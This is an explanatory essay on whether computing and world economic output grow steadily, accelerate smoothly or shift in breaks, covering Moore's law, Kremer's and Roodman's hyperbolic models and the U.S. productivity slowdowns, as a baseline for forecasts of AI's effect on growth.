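# Smooth trends or breaks: long-run growth in computing and the economy, and the baseline for AI forecasts

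## Exponentials, accelerating curves and breaks: what is in dispute

Computing power and world economic output have both grown enormously over the periods for which we have records or usable estimates. To forecast the effect of artificial intelligence on growth, forecasters have to start from those records to estimate a baseline, which is the growth that would have happened without it. Many economists expect that baseline to be a steady few percent a year. Other researchers point out that growth has sped up over the long run, and argue about whether it did so gradually or in a few sudden shifts.

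Part of the disagreement comes from how far back people look. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while gross world product (the total output of the world economy) has accelerated over the last 10,000 years. He defines "explosive growth" as growth above 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Some curves that fit history reach that rate within a few decades without assuming any new cause, while others never reach it.

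### Logarithmic scales and growth rates

On an ordinary graph, world output since 10,000 BCE looks flat and then shoots up at the right-hand edge. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, redraws it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion dollars are evenly spaced. Exponential growth, which has a fixed doubling time, appears on this scale as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, curves upward even on this scale.

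Researchers often report growth as the yearly change in a quantity's logarithm, so the rate depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms (base e, about 2.718), a rate of r means that the quantity multiplies by e^r each year and doubles in 0.693/r years. With base-10 logarithms, it multiplies by 10^r each year and doubles in 0.301/r years. At the growth rates of whole economies, natural-log rates and ordinary percentages hardly differ. For example, a natural-log rate of 0.03 a year is growth of about 3.05%.

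Natural-log growth rates and ordinary percentage rates differ a lot in computing. Jorgenson, in *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, reports that the number of transistors on Intel's processors rose from 2,300 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, and puts the growth at 34 percent a year. That is a natural-log rate, so the number is multiplied by e^0.34, or about 1.40, each year. A reader who compounds 34 percent as an ordinary percentage gets 11 million transistors in 2000, about a quarter of the actual number.

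Base-10 rates are even easier to misread. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* puts the improvement in the 1980s and 1990s at an order of magnitude every four years. That is a base-10 rate of 0.25 a year, equivalent to a yearly factor of 1.78 and a doubling time of about 14 months. Misreading the 0.25 as a natural-log rate would give a yearly factor of only 1.28.

### What Moore's law says

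The best-known trend in computing began as a claim about manufacturing cost. Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, argued that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, then, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 and wrote that it had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year". He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

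By 1975 the yearly doubling had roughly held. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth into its sources. The number of components per chip had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", largely from wasting less of the surface on isolation and connections. He thought such improvements could add at most another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law, his newer data also included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips.

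The revision was large, because a decade of yearly doublings multiplies the count by 1,024, while a decade of doublings every two years multiplies it by 32. It was also accurate, at least for Intel's processors. The counts Jorgenson gives for 1971 to 2000 imply a doubling time of 2.05 years. Moore's 1975 paper is a rare case of someone forecasting a change of slope. He did it by asking what drove the trend, since extending the line would have missed the change.

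Later versions of the law differ from both of Moore's. Jorgenson attributes a doubling time of 18 to 24 months to the 1965 article, but the article gave one year. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, traces the 18-month figure to memory chips, whose makers brought out a new generation with four times the capacity every three years. Intel's *Press Kit* now gives two years "with minimal rise in cost", which adds a claim about price. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* notes that people have since extended the law to almost every measure of hardware performance.

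The stretching matters because a component count does not measure speed or price. Clock speeds levelled off about two decades ago, as the trade publication Data Center Knowledge reported, and chip makers turned to putting several processing cores on each chip. Flamm finds that gains in microprocessor performance fell off sharply after 2000. Growth in price-performance, the amount of computation per second that a unit of inflation-adjusted money buys, seems to have slowed later. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took new chip types and cloud computing into account and found that the fall in the cost of computation slowed only from the mid-2010s. The claim that Moore's law slowed in the early 2000s can therefore be right about clock speed but wrong about price-performance. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, measures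 how many standard computations a machine performs per second and what they cost, rather than counting components, and his series breaks sharply around the Second World War.

### Jumps, trend breaks and bends

Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year. A jump is a sudden rise in output, say of 20 percent, after which growth returns to 3 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the line moves up and then runs parallel to its old path, permanently about six years ahead. A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate at some date, say from 3 to 4 percent. Output then takes 18 years to get 20 percent ahead of the old path, and the gap keeps widening. A bend is the same change in the growth rate spread over several decades, so it can't be assigned a date.

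Trend breaks matter more than jumps in the long run but are harder to see. Five years after growth rises from 3 to 4 percent a year, output is only 5 percent above its old path, a gap that ordinary fluctuations can hide.

Even a visible break may not last. After 1995 the American economy grew faster than forecasters had expected. Jorgenson describes one camp of economists that saw information technology as a run of lucky but temporary shocks and another that saw a permanent improvement in growth prospects. Semiconductor prices had started to fall faster in 1994 and 1995, which he traced to chip makers moving from a three-year product cycle to a two-year one. He warned that this shift might be temporary. Flamm dates the end of the two-year cycle to 2014, so the change lasted nearly two decades. It was a trend break for someone forecasting 2005 from the year 2000, even though it looks temporary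 in the whole record.

The line between a break and a bend is also one of degree. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats history as a series of exponential "modes" such as farming and industry, and combines an old mode x with a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is very large, the total equals whichever mode is larger, so the growth rate switches at once. The switch takes time when a = 1, because the total is then the sum of the two modes. If the old mode grows at 1 percent a year and the new one at 4 percent, total growth takes about 146 years to go from a tenth to nine tenths of the way between the two rates with a = 1, and about 15 years with a = 10. An observer with fifty years of data from the middle of the slow transition would see only smooth acceleration, although the economy was just moving from one steady growth rate to another.

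### One equation for the smooth curves

A single equation covers both steady exponential growth and the hyperbolic kind, in which the growth rate rises with a power of the level:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the level of the quantity, s is a constant, and B determines how the growth rate changes with y. Each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. If B is zero, the growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. As y increases, the growth rate falls if B is negative and rises if B is positive.

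Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, takes the equation from a 1960 paper on world population by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. That paper also gave a reason why B might be positive. Exponential growth doesn't require populations to interact, since two populations that each grow at 3 percent also grow at 3 percent when counted together. But people copy one another's inventions and compete for the same land, so the size of the whole population affects how fast it grows. If copying matters more than competition, B is positive.

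Write g for today's growth rate and y₀ for today's level. For any B other than zero, the level after t years is

y = y₀ × (1 − B × g × t)^(−1/B)

With a positive B, the bracket shrinks to zero after 1/(B × g) years, and y becomes infinite. For example, with B = 1 and growth of 3 percent today, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3 and the one after that 4.2. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into 33 years.

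The table starts from 3 percent growth, compounded continuously, and compares B = 0, B = 1 and B = 0.55, Roodman's estimate for world output since 10,000 BCE.

| | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output after 10 years (today = 1) | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| Output after 30 years | 2.5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Output after 50 years | 4.5 | 24 | already infinite |
| Growth rate in year 30 | 3% | 5.9% | 30% |
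| Years until the curve diverges | never | 61 | 33 |

After ten years the highest and lowest paths are about 6 percent apart, a gap that one deep recession could create or erase, so we can learn very little about B from a decade of data. With B = 1, the economy reaches Davidson's threshold for explosive growth after thirty years. With B = 0.55, it reaches that threshold after about 55 years, when output is about 66 times today's.

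No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation has to fail before the date when it predicts infinity. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted it to population and got Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. That failure is evidence against extending the curve into the future, but much weaker evidence about whether it describes the centuries before 1960.

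An accelerating curve need not diverge, meaning reach infinity in finite time. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level, for example, growth speeds up forever but the level always stays finite. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* considers, for computing hardware, both accelerating curves that diverge and ones that don't. "Hyperbolic growth" sometimes means only B = 1, where the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines that hypothesis and finds it poorly supported. Evidence against B = 1 specifically would not rule out B = 0.55, which also diverges, though at a later date.

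### Two meanings of "baseline"

"Baseline" can mean the past trend carried forward or what would have happened without AI. The two differ because past growth already includes the effects of many inventions. A trend of 3 percent, for example, includes whatever electricity and computers did for the economy. Extending that trend assumes that inventions of similar importance will keep arriving, and AI may be the next one. A forecaster who adds the whole effect of AI to the trend therefore counts some of it twice. If the older sources of growth are weakening, the path without AI lies below the trend.

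Roodman gives an example of each meaning. The first, which he calls the inside view, is built from present conditions. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from 1 percent a year to 0.7 percent by 2100. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, and the faster growth of poorer countries should fade as they catch up. This suggests that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less. He leaves AI out of this forecast as a "wild card", so any growth from AI would come on top of the 2.5 percent. The second example, his fitted curve with B = 0.55, is an extrapolation. He suggests that if output does increase greatly, as the curve projects, AI is the most plausible cause, so the curve already includes AI's effect.

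The choice of baseline changes how surprising a forecast looks. According to the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, its researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated in a draft report that there is about an 80 percent chance of AI driving world growth to 20 or 30 percent a year by 2100. Compared with steady growth of 3 percent, that would be a huge departure, so the forecast would need strong evidence. On the B = 0.55 curve in the table, growth passes 20 percent after about 52 years, so the growth rate she forecast would not be a departure from the trend.

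Hanson plots the growth rate of world product against its level. On such a graph, with both scales logarithmic, the competing interpretations of the record have different shapes. If growth is steadily exponential, the points scatter around a flat line, and the faster and slower periods are noise or catching up. If growth accelerates smoothly, the points follow one rising line through both the farming and industrial revolutions. If growth moves through separate regimes, the points form a staircase, with long periods at one rate, each followed by a climb to a faster rate that the previous period gave little reason to expect.

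## The case that growth is steadily exponential

The best evidence for a constant growth rate comes from the United States. Output per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars, and on a logarithmic scale the rise is close to a straight line. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, puts average growth between 1870 and 2007 at 2.03 percent a year. Growth averaged 2.06 percent in the first half of the twentieth century, which included two world wars and the Great Depression, and 2.16 percent from 1950 to 2007.

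The Depression is the one event that stands out on the graph. Output per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years, but by 1939 it was passing its earlier peak, and a decade later the economy was growing steadily again. The Depression left no lasting jump or trend break. A straight line fitted to the years 1880 to 1929 and extended to 1987 misses the actual level by only about 5 percent.

Electricity, the internal combustion engine and semiconductors all spread during these 150 years, but Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, points out that none of them made growth faster. He suggests that a new technology of this importance every few decades may be what kept growth at 2 percent. On that view, AI might keep growth at 2 percent for a few more decades rather than raise it.

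The record is a little less steady than the graph suggests. U.S. growth averaged 1.76 percent before 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) attributes part of the increase to better price indexes and to counting some intellectual investment as output. The choice of country is a bigger concern. Britain was substantially richer than the United States early in the twentieth century but poorer by 1929. Japan's output per person reached 86 percent of the American level in 1995, then fell to 75 percent. Economists use the United States to represent the richest countries because it ended up leading them, so they have picked a country whose growth held up.

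### Why the rate might stay constant

Jones's explanation starts from the fact that using an idea doesn't use it up. One more tractor helps one farmer, while a better tractor design can help every farmer. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, and its long-run growth depends on growth in the number of people looking for new ones. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

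growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity were constant, twice as many researchers would produce twice the growth rate. To test this, Bloom and colleagues divided American spending on research, software and other intellectual products by the earnings of college-educated men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Over the same period, growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, fell by a factor of 1.8. Research productivity must therefore have fallen by a factor of 41, the product of these two changes.

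It may look like a coincidence that rising effort and falling productivity should so nearly cancel. Fernald and Jones use a model in which they tend to cancel by themselves:

new ideas per year = β × R × A^φ

Here R is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, β is a constant, and φ determines whether existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, β × R × A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, a larger stock of ideas lowers the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve. The growth rate of ideas then falls when it is above the growth rate of researchers divided by (1 − φ) and rises when it is below, so it settles at that value.

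Between 1950 and 2007 the number of researchers grew by 4.2 percent a year and the stock of ideas by 1.61 percent, so 1 − φ is about 2.6. At that value, keeping ideas growing at the same rate takes about six times as many researchers each time the stock of ideas doubles. Fernald and Jones assume constant growth when they derive this number, so it isn't independent evidence that growth is constant. But the model shows how steadily rising research effort could produce a steady growth rate.

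Computer chips are the clearest example. Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor density doubled every two years, and measured research effort by adding up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. A doubling took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Other ways of counting research across the industry give increases of 8 to 26 times. The true increase could be smaller if the data omit early research by firms that later disappeared, or if researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work. Even if useful effort grew at only half the estimated rate, it would have increased about fourfold. They also found that research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and fell in more than 85 percent of the firms they studied.

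Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on Bloom and colleagues' paper, objects to treating exponential growth as the norm. After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. The objection does not affect the counts of researchers, but it weakens the idea that growth continues at a constant percentage rate when nothing intervenes. According to Bloom and colleagues' own evidence, constant growth required a growing research effort.

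That expansion has limits. Jones divides the 2 percent growth since the 1950s roughly as follows:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of effort going into research | 0.7 |
| Rising education | 0.5 |
| Better matching of talent to jobs | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

Of these, only population growth could continue indefinitely, and women in high-income countries now have 1.7 children on average, too few to keep the population constant. So if Jones is right about why growth was steady, growth should eventually slow. New researchers in China and India, or AI that does research, could delay that. His argument supports 2 percent much better as a description of past growth than as a forecast of growth without AI.

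### How computing could grow at a steady rate

Individual computing technologies usually improve almost exponentially at first, then slow and level off in an S-shaped curve. Clock speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, then levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz. For nearly thirty years, engineers could shrink transistors without raising the heat from each unit of chip area, a method known as Dennard scaling. This stopped working once transistors became small enough to leak current, and heat limited clock speeds. Chipmakers then kept total performance rising by putting several cores on each chip.

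A chain of S-curves can add up to roughly exponential growth. Suppose a new technology arrives every 15 years, each with a ceiling 100 times higher than the last. Performance then rises 100-fold every 15 years, or 36 percent a year on average, with slower growth when one technology is levelling off and the next has yet to take over. The futurist Ray Kurzweil explained a century of growth in computing speed this way, as a succession of five families of technology. Energy efficiency also kept rising as the hardware changed completely, with computations per kilowatt-hour doubling about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009.

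The chain explains how growth can outlast any one technology, but not why the rate should be constant. For that, something has to keep the steps regular. If the technologies in the example arrived every 10 years, growth would be 58 percent a year. If they arrived on the original schedule but each ceiling were only 10 times higher than the last, growth would be 17 percent a year.

In the chip industry, shared planning may have kept growth steady. A consortium of industry associations published a common schedule, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. A chip maker designing a future product has to assume its suppliers will have the right equipment ready. The suppliers aim for the date their customers expect, and a firm that falls behind the schedule loses sales. As Bloom and colleagues note, people in the industry often treat the doubling of density as a target for research.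 Each step also looks manageable, since halving a component's area means cutting its length and width by only about 30 percent.

If firms fixed the rate and then spent whatever it took to meet it, that would explain both the regularity of Moore's law and the 18-fold rise in researchers. But firms can keep to a schedule only while it is physically possible and buyers will pay for the result. Schedules can also change. Jorgenson attributes the move to a two-year product cycle in the mid-1990s to stiffer competition. Nor did planning prevent the later slowdown in processor performance. A forecaster who extends a partly self-fulfilling trend therefore assumes that firms will keep finding the target both possible and worth the money.

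### The productivity shifts of 1973, 1995 and 2004

The main objection to a constant rate is that American productivity growth slowed around 1973, sped up around 1995 and slowed again around 2004. The table gives Jones's figures for annual percentage growth in output per person and in output per hour worked in private business.

| | Output per person | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 (per hour: from 1948) | 2.50 | 3.3 |
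| 1973–1995 | 1.82 | 1.6 |
| 1995–2007 | 2.13 | 2.8 |

Growth in output per hour halved after 1973, but growth in output per person fell by only about a quarter, partly because hours worked per person rose. According to Merchants and Mechanics' blog post *One Hundred and Fifty Years of American Growth* (2017), this rise came in the 1960s and 1970s, as the baby boomers and many more women took jobs. Some of the steadiness of the 2 percent line therefore comes from a one-time change in who works, and the boomers' retirement is now reducing hours per person.

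The 1973 slowdown was also international, which makes it hard to dismiss the American figures as noise. Reed College's *Case of the Day* gives estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison for six rich countries. Between 1950–73 and 1973–87, growth in total factor productivity fell from 2.14 to 0.50 percent a year in Germany, from 1.79 to 0.61 percent in France and from 1.20 to 0.23 percent in Japan. Of the six, only Britain avoided a slowdown.

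Defenders of the constant rate reply that these are swings about a trend. Even after 22 years of growth at 1.82 percent, output per person was less than 5 percent below where growth of 2.03 percent would have put it. The swings also reversed, at least in part. Jones's figures imply that output per person grew by an average of about 2.06 percent a year from 1870 to 1973, and by 2.50 percent a year from 1950 to 1973. As a forecast of growth from 1973 to 1995, the long average was off by 0.24 percentage points and the recent pace by 0.68. The long average was also the better forecast in 1995, when it missed growth over the next 12 years by 0.11 points, compared with 0.31 for the recent pace.

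Anyone who took the latest pace as permanent would have done worse both times. But two cases are few, and output per person is the measure that favours the defenders. The shifts in output per hour can be read differently. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Robert Gordon, who considers the fast growth of 1996 to 2004 temporary and expects productivity growth to return, at best, to its pace between 1973 and 1996. If he is right, the trend itself fell in 1973 and information technology interrupted the slowdown for a few years.

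Only a lasting departure from the trend would refute the defenders of steady exponential growth. The Depression opened a large gap, but it later closed. The slowdown of the mid-2000s is the best candidate so far. According to Jones, total factor productivity in American private business grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and by only 0.6 percent from 2003 to 2022. In *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023) consider whether the financial crisis or a weaker underlying trend explains the slowdown in the United States and Europe. They find the two explanations hard to separate, but note that the American slowdown began before the crisis, which points to a weaker trend. They also see little sign that the pandemic changed the slow growth path.

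Fisher (2025), in *De-industrialization and the Great Productivity Slowdown*, argues that productivity growth in advanced economies has been slowing since long before 2007–09, largely because of the shift away from industry, and that there was no break in those years. CIIP's *G7 growth since 1990* (2026), from a policy group at Cambridge, finds that output per worker has grown more slowly in all seven countries since around 1990, although growth in American output per hour sped up for a time after 1995. A gradual decline would count against a constant growth rate as much as a break would.

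The American case is still unsettled. *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) finds that US productivity has grown faster than in many peer economies, and Jones still finds that a 2 percent line fits output per person well in data to 2022. Defenders of steady growth would have a stronger claim if they said in advance how long a departure can last before it counts as a new trend. The slowdown after 1973 lasted 22 years, so a slow period of 30 years or more would be hard to call a temporary swing. If growth ran at 1.3 percent instead of 2 percent for 30 years, output per person would be 19 percent below the line. Several decades of 4 percent growth would also refute the constant rate.

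### How far back the steady rate goes

The steady rate covers about 150 years. According to the blog Nintil's calculations from Maddison's data, American output per person has grown by 1.95 percent a year since 1870 but by 1.76 percent since 1800, which implies roughly 1.4 percent from 1800 to 1870. In Jones's longer series, for Western Europe and the United States together, output per person did not grow between the years 1 and 1000, and grew by less than 0.2 percent a year from 1000 to 1820. Growth then rose to 1.24 percent a year from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94 percent from 1900 to 2006.

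Jones accepts that growth accelerated over the long run, and says the stable modern record is a misleading guide to earlier history. In the models he describes, as in von Foerster's argument, people share ideas but compete for land. Better technology therefore mostly increased the population and did little to raise incomes. The larger population found more ideas, so growth sped up.

That feedback has weakened, since people in rich countries now have fewer children despite far higher incomes. Defenders therefore have a reason to trust the last 150 years more than earlier centuries. By the same reasoning, growth could accelerate again if higher output led to more researchers without more births. Fernald and Jones consider the extreme case, in which machines replace labour entirely, and note that growth rates could then explode, with incomes becoming infinite in finite time.

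## The case that growth accelerates smoothly

Researchers who see smooth acceleration treat the steady growth of the last 150 years as a short piece of a much longer curve. In their view, growth speeds up because a larger economy supports more inventors and better technology helps people make the next improvement. If this feedback has operated all along, the growth rate should rise gradually, and the farming and industrial revolutions don't each need a separate explanation.

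### Kurzweil's curve for computing

Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 could buy, after inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The points curved upward on a logarithmic scale. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

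The machines belong to five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argues that engineers improve each technology until they can't improve it further, then move to another that improves faster. In a piece for the online magazine Edge, he gives the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers made smaller until they could shrink them no further. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and a sixth technology to take over.

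These handovers don't by themselves make growth accelerate, since a regular chain of technologies gives a steady average rate. Kurzweil's reason for expecting acceleration, in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, is that people put more resources into computing as it gets cheaper. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the argument into equations. Suppose that computing power is proportional to our knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Knowledge then grows at a constant rate. If progress also depends on the resources going into computing, the equation becomes

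growth rate of knowledge = constant × resources

Kurzweil assumes that resources grow exponentially, so the growth rate does too. He calls this "double exponential" growth, and the curve he fits to the twentieth-century data is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The growth rate rises 3.4-fold each century. The doubling time therefore falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, and S passes 10^16 around 2023.

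Kurzweil's derivation is less convincing than the curve. His equation implies that a 3.4-fold rise per century required resources to grow by about 1.2 percent a year. But Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort on chips grew by nearly 7 percent a year between 1971 and 2014. The equation leaves out the falling productivity of research, which probably offset most of the extra effort.

A double exponential grows at an ever-increasing rate but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil also considered hyperbolic curves, which do, but rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. His doubling times, which fell from three years around 1930 to one year in 2000, can't settle the question because they are also consistent with a hyperbolic curve. The doubling time on such a curve falls linearly, and at that pace it would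 reach zero in 2035.

### Six long records of information technology

Ten years later, Béla Nagy and three colleagues tested the idea on more data. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* covers six series: storage per unit of volume, cable bandwidth, calculations per second, and the cost of each. Five begin in the nineteenth century. The storage data run from punch cards through magnetic tape to optical disks. Nagy and his colleagues kept only record-setting technologies, so each series shows the best performance available at the time.

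Koh and Magee, who collected the data, had described all six trends as roughly exponential after fitting straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Nagy's team found that the points curved away from these lines and that neighbouring points tended to deviate in the same direction. Such points carry less information than independent ones, so a test that ignores this correlation overstates the evidence. The team allowed for it when comparing four curves.

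| Curve | Growth rate | Diverges? | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | No | 4 |
| Two-piece exponential | Changes once, at a date the data choose | No | 6 |
| Double exponential | Rises exponentially with time | No | 5 |
| Hyperbolic | Rises with a power of the level | Yes | 5 |

The exponential is the hyperbolic curve with B set to zero, but B was statistically significantly above zero in all six series. The two-piece curve also fit better than the exponential in all six, even in a test that allowed for its two extra parameters. This is good evidence that computing technology did not improve at a constant rate over the whole period.

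The evidence that the acceleration was smooth is much weaker. To compare the other curves, Nagy's team used a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes each additional parameter. The two-piece exponential, which has a break in it, scored better than the hyperbolic curve in five of the six series, and the hyperbolic curve scored better than Kurzweil's double exponential in four. These differences were too small to rank the curves. The team still expects the two-piece curve to forecast poorly, because a forecaster who allows one break has no reason to rule out another. That is a fair objection to using the curve for forecasting, but there may still have been breaks in the past.

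They also doubt that the trends can last. If the hyperbolic curve is right, something has to end the growth before the date when the curve goes to infinity, though their estimates of that date are too uncertain to be useful. Growth may stop at physical limits, or sooner because of rising costs. They cite a claim that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years. They warn that a curve which fits past data closely may still predict badly.

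Some later data count against acceleration. Rieber and a co-author extended Koh and Magee's series in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* and found that computations per dollar were still growing roughly exponentially. Growth in memory chip capacity had slowed. Capacity quadrupled every three years until 1998, then doubled every two years, and then doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Together with the slowdown in price-performance that Coyle and Hampton date to the mid-2010s, these results make continued acceleration a poor default forecast for computing hardware, even if growth did accelerate over the last century as a whole.

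### How more people could mean faster growth

The economic case has a clearer mechanism. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combines two old ideas, that technology limits population and that people create technology:

1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people.
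2. Better technology gets more output from a fixed amount of land.
3. Higher income lets the population grow until crowding pushes income back to its old level. If land earns a third of output, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people.
4. The larger population finds ideas faster, and the cycle repeats at a higher speed.

Putting the steps together gives

population growth rate = r × p / (1 − α)

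where p is population, r is research productivity per person, and 1 − α is land's share of output. Twice as many people grow twice as fast, so B = 1. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, there would be no link between the size of the population and its growth rate.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.03. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. The table compares the growth rates the line predicts with the growth that followed each date.

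| Year | Population (millions) | Growth on Kremer's line (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58 | 2.02 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33 | 1.81 |

The ancient figures are rough, but Kremer points out that random errors would weaken the pattern he found. If historians put the population of some year too low, growth after that year looks faster than it was, so small populations appear to grow quickly. The pattern also holds when he uses only the data after 200 BC.

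Kremer finds that among societies that had no contact with each other, those with larger initial populations had faster growth in both technology and population. This is important support because population and growth could have risen together worldwide by coincidence, but that would not explain differences between isolated regions. Populous countries are often not the inventive ones, but Kremer argues that countries in contact are a poor test because they share technology. Belgium, for example, had fewer people than Zaire but could use ideas from at least as many.

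Growth can accelerate even though research finds that ideas are getting harder to find. If land's share of output is a third, doubling technology eventually supports eight times as many people. Growth then accelerates as long as doubling technology again in the same time takes less than eight times the research effort.

Growth can keep accelerating in Roodman's model despite a steeper rise in research costs, because capital and education also grow with output and land matters less. In the version he uses as an illustration, doubling technology eventually raises output about a thousandfold, since the added output supports more people, machines and schooling, which raise output again. His estimate for American research, based on Bloom and colleagues' data, implies that each doubling of technology requires about a 16-fold increase in research spending. A thousandfold rise in output can easily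 cover that, so growth in the model accelerates even though each idea costs more than the last.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

Kremer's equation describes a smooth path, while real history includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman's model of gross world product adds them:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

The constant δ mostly covers losses, such as machines wearing out. Because growth depends on the size of the economy, shocks have lasting effects. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and an early invention speeds up later growth. Roodman ran twenty simulated histories from the estimated output of 10,000 BCE. One diverged by 3000 BCE, while others still had not by 5000 CE.

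Divergence came out as almost certain, though he had hoped that randomness would make it merely possible. His estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. With output starting at its 2019 level, the median year of divergence is 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way. The probability that the economy never diverges is about 10^−69. That number holds only if the best-fit version of the model is right, because it allows for future shocks but not for the possibility that the feedback has stopped working.

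The 2047 date also depends on how Roodman's model derives growth from the level of output, ignoring how fast the economy has recently been growing. Leaving shocks and δ aside, an economy that diverges in 28 years with B = 0.55 must already be growing at about 6.5 percent a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.6 percent a year, so the forecast requires growth to nearly double right away. In the simple hyperbolic equation with the same B, starting from 3.6 percent growth moves the date to around 2070, and starting from 3 percent moves it to 2080, 61 years out.

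Roodman reports that actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his simulations, but this is less impressive because he fitted the model to the same data. In a harder test, he fitted the model only to data before a given date and checked where the next observation fell among the simulated outcomes. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, 1870 and 1913 were both above the 90th, and the four observations since 1990 were all low. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which is a substantial concession because his model is meant to explain growth without breaks.

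His theoretical argument is stronger. It starts with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, the economy invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises fourfold. The next generation can then invest four times as much, so each input triples and output rises ninefold. In the generation after that, output rises 49-fold. Economists usually get steady growth instead by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate that output doesn't affect.

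Jones has proposed population growth as the most natural candidate for such a fixed rate. Roodman objects that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in output per person stayed fairly constant. Jones can reply that a rising share of researchers and better education offset this decline, but those sources of growth are temporary. So neither side can treat steady growth in output per person as a law. Roodman thinks it might be a pause of a century or so in a longer acceleration.

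### The slowdown after 1960

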